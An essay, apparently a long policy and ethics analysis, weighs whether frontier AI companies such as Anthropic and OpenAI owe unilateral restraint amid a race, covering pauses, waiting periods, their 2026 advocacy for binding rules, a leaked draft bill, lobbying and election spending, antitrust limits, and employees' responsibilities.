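Estimates of *k* are easily biased, because every developer can persuade itself that it is more careful than average, even though they can't all be. A company should therefore give little weight to a high *k* that rests only on its own opinion of its rivals. Outside evaluators could help by comparing how well companies secure, test and monitor their models.

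RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well when your company builds advanced AI quickly, and only about 60 per cent when a rival does. This assumes that the company wins the race if it continues, and that nothing better than a rival's win can follow if it stops. If a joint slowdown would have a 95 per cent chance of going well, and will happen only if the company stops first, stopping could be the better bet.

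| If the company continues | Chance that things go well | Chance of a joint slowdown needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| It is certain to get there first | 80% | 57% |
| It has an even chance of getting there first | 70% | 29% |
| The same, but its own odds are only 70%, not 80% | 65% | 14% |

A 57 per cent chance that rivals and governments will follow seems very optimistic, but a 14 per cent chance doesn't. People who share the same general worries about AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions about stopping, because they disagree about who will win the race, how much more careful the company is, and how others would react. There is little evidence on the last point. Other companies copied a safety framework that required little of them, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for weeks after their own accidents, but no frontier developer has tried a long voluntary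 stop.

These uncertainties don't automatically favour going ahead. The developer's activity creates the risk and the public bears it, so the developer should have to produce evidence that stopping would make matters worse, rather than the public having to prove that it wouldn't.

### Four ways to hold back

A developer can pause, go more slowly, or keep its pace and adopt stricter safeguards, although much of the debate considers only continuing at full speed or closing the company. The strength of the race argument differs for each of these three options.

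The argument has very little force against most safeguards. A developer that filters out requests for help with biological weapons, or lets outsiders inspect its work, loses some money and convenience but seldom loses its lead. Better security can even slow the race by keeping rivals from catching up through theft. Premise 2 is false for these measures because they reduce the danger from the developer's own models whatever its rivals do, so the developer has an obligation to adopt them now. The exception is protection that no company can achieve alone, such as security against the most capable states. A developer can reasonably ask for government help with that, but it still has to decide whether to train a model that it can't protect.

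Delaying a release is a limited safeguard because it reduces misuse by the public but does not stop the company from using the model internally. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research, the model may do most of the harm before anyone outside the company can buy it.

A slower pace can reduce that danger. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating *when* developers in a given country, or the world, create AI above a specified level of capability. One company can't control that date alone, but it can control how quickly it uses each model to build the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. If a company trained four frontier models a year, waiting 14 days each time would keep its newest model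 out of capability research for 56 days of the year, while waiting 60 to 90 days would keep it out for 240 to 360.

This gap between the two waits is defensible if rivals would use the extra time to overtake. The gap also gives Anthropic a reason to test whether they would, by gradually lengthening the wait and reporting what happens. Amodei says the wait may grow. A company that asks everyone to accept a limit should get as close to that limit as it safely can and explain what stops it from going further.

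A pause in training is a larger sacrifice, though how large depends on its length. A company three months ahead can pause for six weeks and remain ahead. Until its rivals catch up, it can't argue that pausing lets less careful companies set the pace. It can also resume training if its rivals race on, or extend the pause if they join in. So a leading company whose safety work has fallen behind can't use the race argument to refuse a pause shorter than its lead. For longer pauses, the answer depends on the disputed values in the replacement test.

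Shutting down is the hardest option to justify by its results. It might cause the greatest alarm, but the company could do it only once, and its researchers and computers would probably go to its rivals. A company that wanted to send the same message could stop training more capable models and have its staff work on safety and on a joint slowdown until its money ran out.

Yet Amodei accepts that stopping could be right for a reason other than its results. In November he wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He didn't make this conditional on rivals stopping too. If Anthropic should stop in that case even though others would carry on, premise 3 is false, because the effect on the total risk isn't a company's only possible reason not to build something dangerous.

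The promise would mean more if Anthropic said what would change its mind. Few developers will ever find proof that AI can't be safe, and a company with a lot of money at stake can always hope that the next round of safety work will succeed. Anthropic could name in advance the test results or the estimated chance of catastrophe at which it would stop, and let evaluators with no financial interest in the company decide whether it had reached that point.

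## AI developers as advocates of binding rules

A developer that keeps training more capable models may still claim to be doing its duty if it asks governments to restrain the whole field, including itself. This is step 5 of the deferral argument, that seeking and obeying binding rules is enough. Frontier developers can't credibly claim that political action is futile, as an ordinary voter might, because legislators ask for their advice and they can afford lobbyists. They have also asked for rules more openly than most industries do. Whether these requests can substitute for restraint depends on what they asked for and how else they used their influence.

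### What developers asked for in 2026

In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that requiring companies to publish their safety practices was no longer enough. He wanted government to regulate frontier models like aircraft, requiring tests by a qualified third party and having the power to block a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the essay, would limit the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

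In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on governments to help control the speed of AI development. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and their companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states. On 29 September the leading developers signed an accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe it in *AI leaders beg* as a voluntary promise to "self-police", so it isn't a binding rule.

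Amodei's June proposal covered the release of models, which leaves a company free to use a dangerous model internally. On 30 November he asked for much broader rules. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), the new outline would let government block training as well, and would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model began training or internal use. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and could not pass certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

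On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. As VandeHei and Allen describe the plan, companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. If that is right, good safety research doesn't entitle a company to cross the last threshold, whether or not there is a law against it.

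### What governments did

VandeHei and Allen found on 2 December that no new laws had followed Amodei's September essay. A 269-page bipartisan bill published in Congress in June would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July.

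President Trump was an obstacle to binding rules. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails if they left the United States close to or ahead of China, so he may not oppose every bill. If he vetoed one, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

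Some binding rules already applied to developers. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring them to disclose their safety practices. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in that group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that Anthropic chose. None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models.

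### How they treated bills that could pass

A company risks little by endorsing a law that the president would probably veto, just as ExxonMobil risked little by supporting a carbon tax that its own lobbyist thought would never pass. How a company treats bills with a real chance of becoming law is better evidence of whether it wants binding rules.

| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adopted 2024 | Signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025 | Lobbied against treating its general-purpose models as high-risk; signed the code in 2025 |
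| California's SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed it and said Congress should legislate instead |
| California's SB 53, passed 2025 | Endorsed it before it passed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed 2025 | Supported it | Expressed support when the governor signed it |

Time magazine revealed OpenAI's European lobbying in 2023, when Altman was touring the world to call for AI regulation. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model isn't dangerous in itself and that the risk depends on its use. The argument was reasonable at the time, and it also served OpenAI's commercial interests because the company sold such models.

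SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies mainly for harm that had happened or was imminent, and less for poor precautions beforehand, so its amendments weakened the bill. Amodei defends the amendments in a long December 2026 post, translated in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He thought the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it, and Anthropic was not yet large. He spent weeks talking to companies about their objections and drafting alternatives, but they still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic then sent its letter of cautious support, and Amodei phoned the governor.

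The veto fits Amodei's prediction but doesn't prove that weakening the bill was good strategy, because the weaker version failed too. SB 53 is better evidence for his approach. Amodei says that Anthropic had drafted something stronger, that the bill's authors compromised to persuade another large company to be neutral, and that the law then helped Anthropic promote stricter bills in other states. A company that wants binding rules may reasonably accept a weak law if legislators can strengthen it later.

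### The draft bill that leaked

By that standard, the bill that Anthropic privately offered to Congress in 2026 was a mistake. Politico published the draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

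Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, though, on security and on AI that automates AI research.

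The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, which lawyers call preemption. Suppose state laws would remove a tenth of the danger, and a federal law would cancel them but remove only a twentieth. The federal law would bind every developer in the country but leave people less safe. Anyone with a duty to seek binding rules therefore also has to consider what those rules would replace.

Anthropic had recognised this in June, when it said Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. The framework also asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, but the draft left this out. Amodei concedes in the December post that the preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have made the text look like a complete bill. He adds that he hadn't read the text, because it wasn't part of a major effort to get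 a bill passed. The company saw it as one piece of a longer process, and his ideas about pace were to come later.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, had already said in October that the draft left out some of what the company wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it is asking for. This seems right, because a busy congressional office may treat the draft as the most that Anthropic wants and bargain down from there. Still, Anthropic accepted part of the criticism within days and now says that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can build on. How it acts on the next bill will be a better guide to its intentions than the draft or the apology.

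### Lobbying and election money

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as before, and Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September. These totals don't show whether the companies lobbied for or against a rule.

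The sums spent on elections are much larger, and it is easier to see which side they favor. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, their leaders and their investors before the November elections. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that hide their donors.

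Two networks dominated the AI industry's spending on the midterms. Brockman and some of OpenAI's investors funded Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation. Public First started later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections.

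Together the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one New York congressional race, for or against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores lost. A legislator elsewhere could easily conclude that writing an AI safety law endangers a career, even though industry money also supported him.

The spending had less obvious effect in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. But Leading the Future had reported $34 million in cash shortly before the vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), and it can use whatever remains to influence the next round of bills.

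### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law gives AI developers a reason most polluters lack for turning to government. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If OpenAI and Google agreed that each would release only one new model a year, customers could plausibly complain that the companies were illegally limiting output.

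A good motive may not save such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh this argument, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception for a risky industry. Amodei's claim that racing makes AI dangerous is similar enough to the engineers' argument to concern a company's lawyers.

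Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason, and he asked for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Both could be right. Companies can usually share a method for testing models without limiting anyone's output, but a joint timetable for training would be much riskier. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

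Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement, because rivals can legally hold the same opinion, and can even act alike if each decides independently. But the case gives every developer a reason to be vague about what it would do if others slowed down. That is unfortunate, because a precise promise to slow down if others do is one of the best ways out of an assurance game.

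Antitrust law forbids certain agreements between AI developers, but each developer may still slow down on its own, and competitors may lobby together for a law that would slow them all. They can also describe a joint plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, although a favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Antitrust law therefore strengthens premise 1, that only binding rules can reduce the risk adequately, but it doesn't support step 4, that nobody owes unilateral restraint, because it lets each company set its own pace.

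### Rules that giants can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while startups and makers of small custom models can't.

Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold would spend 4 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent.

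But a company with $500 million in revenue is hardly a startup. Under the June framework, a company with $20 million in revenue that adapts a small model for hospitals wouldn't have to do anything. Sacks's charge is therefore stronger against rules that have no thresholds, or whose thresholds legislators later lower, than against the rules Anthropic proposed. Governments could reduce the remaining unfairness by funding evaluations with a levy on revenue. A drawback of the exemption is that small models that anyone can download and modify may be dangerous too.

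The waiting period is even harder to explain as protection for incumbents. It delays research as well as costing money, and a company that has just trained the world's best model loses the most by leaving that model out of its research for 60 to 90 days. Companies far behind would not have to wait at all. An equal wait might preserve the leader's position among the few companies near the frontier, which is Karpf's complaint about slowing down together, but it would hardly keep newcomers out.

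Firms can also capture regulation by making it weak. An industry that chooses and pays its own evaluators, and that states can no longer regulate, has less to fear than one facing fifty active state legislatures and no federal law. The leaked draft is more vulnerable to this charge than Amodei's November plan is to Sacks's charge. Amodei says he studied the economics of capture during the fight over SB 1047 and found that critics misapply it to AI. This may answer Sacks, but it doesn't answer the critics who thought his company's own bill was too weak.

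A rule can be good even if some of its supporters profit from it. DuPont made money from the ozone treaty, and the treaty still worked. A better test is whether people with nothing to gain would want the rule, and whether they would change any part that favours its sponsor.

### Companies as authors of their own rules

Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition is driving a race to the bottom, and thinks regulation could change the incentives. But he asks why the industry should police itself, and doesn't want Amodei to set its pace. This worry doesn't require doubting Amodei's sincerity, because an honest person who runs a trillion-dollar company can still overlook the weaknesses in a rule that suits the company.

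Amodei's best reply is that developers know how models behave and how a law would work in practice. His example in the December post is the power to block a release. He thinks making officials justify each decision in court may be stricter than letting them block any model they like, even though it sounds weaker, because officials who never have to explain themselves can become careless about what they approve.

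Under the leaked draft, a model could go on sale unless the government proved its case. This guards against a government that punishes companies it dislikes, which is a reason to consider it. But Amodei's own analogy with aircraft supports the opposite rule, because a manufacturer has to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration before its aircraft can carry passengers. Under that approach, a court could still review an official's decision afterwards and require reasons for it, while the risky product stayed off the market.

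A company's expertise is useful to a regulator only if someone outside the company can tell when it is wrong, so leaving too much of the inspection to the industry is risky. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

Legislators can therefore accept Karpf's objection without ignoring developers. Under Hussain and Moriarty's distinction, a company can answer to a democratic process and supply it with facts without helping to direct it. Developers should give legislators their test results, including the embarrassing ones, and publish any bill they draft. Anthropic circulated its draft in confidence and promised to correct the preemption clause only after outsiders had read the draft.

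### Testing two advocates

Advocacy for binding rules can replace some restraint if it meets the conditions from the earlier discussion of whether seeking rules is enough. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI does well on all of them.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a specific rule that binds itself | Yes, with thresholds, audits and a 60- to 90-day wait | Partly, with capability thresholds and proof of safeguards |
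| Makes an effort in proportion to what it gains from delay | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Doesn't undermine the rule elsewhere | Mostly, except for the leaked draft | Doubtful, given its past opposition and its president's donations |
| Has a chance of success in time | Better in the states than in Congress | Better in the states than in Congress |
| Follows the rule early | Partly, with a 14-day wait and outside evaluators | Partly, with pauses after accidents |

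OpenAI scores lower on the first condition mainly because its proposal is newer and less developed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared standards. The difference will disappear if OpenAI turns its thresholds into rules an inspector could enforce.

A company's effort to win regulation is hard to measure. Campaign Legal Center values Anthropic and OpenAI at close to $1 trillion each, so a law that reduced either company's value by a tenth of one per cent would cost its owners about $1 billion, roughly 280 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in six months. But a fair comparison would also count the money Anthropic has given to Public First's allies and the hostility from parts of the government, which Amodei says arose partly because the company fought for regulation. OpenAI can point to fewer such sacrifices.

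The companies differ more clearly in their other political activity. Anthropic supported three state laws that passed, which is stronger evidence of support for binding rules than any essay. OpenAI opposed or tried to soften several bills before it asked for limits in November 2026. It may have changed its mind as its models became more dangerous, and people should be able to do that without having their old positions held against them forever. But we can't yet tell whether OpenAI has changed more than its tone, because its November proposal hasn't been tested by an actual bill.

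Timing is the hardest condition for both. In September Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. A federal law would have to pass a new Congress, overcome the president's opposition and take effect before then. Amodei has good reason to push for one, since even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is valuable. But by his own timetable, he can't assume the law will come soon enough to make his company's restraint unnecessary.

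Anthropic is therefore doing much of what step 5 requires, and OpenAI has begun to, but neither can treat its advocacy as a full substitute for holding back. Advocacy is the weakest substitute where early compliance would be easy. For example, a company that wants every developer to admit evaluators can admit them now. Advocacy is a better substitute for a long pause, during which a company could lose the lead to a less careful developer.

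### The company, its chief executive and its staff

Most of the duties in this section belong to the company, because only it can decide to delay a training run, open its records to evaluators or instruct its lobbyists. The company is also responsible for what a trade association says on its behalf if it pays the association's fees and does not object.

A chief executive has to answer for how the company uses its powers, but usually can't use them without the board's support. Altman can't promise that OpenAI will stop regardless of what its directors and investors think. He can propose stopping, explain the evidence, and resign if they make him do something he believes is recklessly dangerous. A chief executive also has a smaller duty to read the company's draft of a law it says the world needs, and Amodei was right to accept responsibility for the errors in a draft he hadn't read.

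Executives also spend their own money on politics. Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future were his, not OpenAI's, but the public can fairly judge his politics by them as well as by the statement he signed with Altman. If he now wants shared limits on AI, he could publicly ask the network to stop attacking legislators who write them. Amodei's gift to Public First supports what he says in his essays, though it also helps make elections depend on the industry's money.

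The ordinary employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" face a blunter objection, which is that they were asking government to stop work they were doing themselves and could have stopped immediately. In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio advised, in a headline shown in Hashim's article, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

The usual answer is that if one engineer resigns, the company will hire another, perhaps someone less worried about the danger, and the models will arrive at almost the same time. The engineer is then in much the same position as George, the chemist in Williams's example. This can be a good answer for one person, but it doesn't excuse work that the engineer thinks nobody should ever do. A thousand people acting together can't give this answer, because no company could quickly replace so many skilled staff from a field this small.

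Employees could use their leverage without asking anyone to resign alone. If 400 people at a company know how to train its largest models, they could sign a promise to stop that work once 200 of them had signed, so nobody would lose their job over a protest too small to have an effect. Their legal position would be uncertain, since American labour law mainly protects strikes over pay and working conditions, but antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle for workers at one firm than for rival companies. They also have reason to act soon, because a walkout would slow research less as AI does more of it. Amodei wrote in June that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies.

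An employee who isn't ready to resign can ask to move from making models more capable to making them safer, refuse a particular task, or tell legislators what the company leaves out of its public reports. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Each of these steps is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so a signatory who believes the letter should normally take at least one.

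She also has to be honest about her reasons for staying. An engineer on the security team who has twice persuaded managers to delay a release has evidence that her presence helps. An engineer who trains larger models, holds valuable shares and hopes to have influence some day has little such evidence. Signing the letter was worthwhile for both, but only the first can say she is already doing something about the danger it describes.
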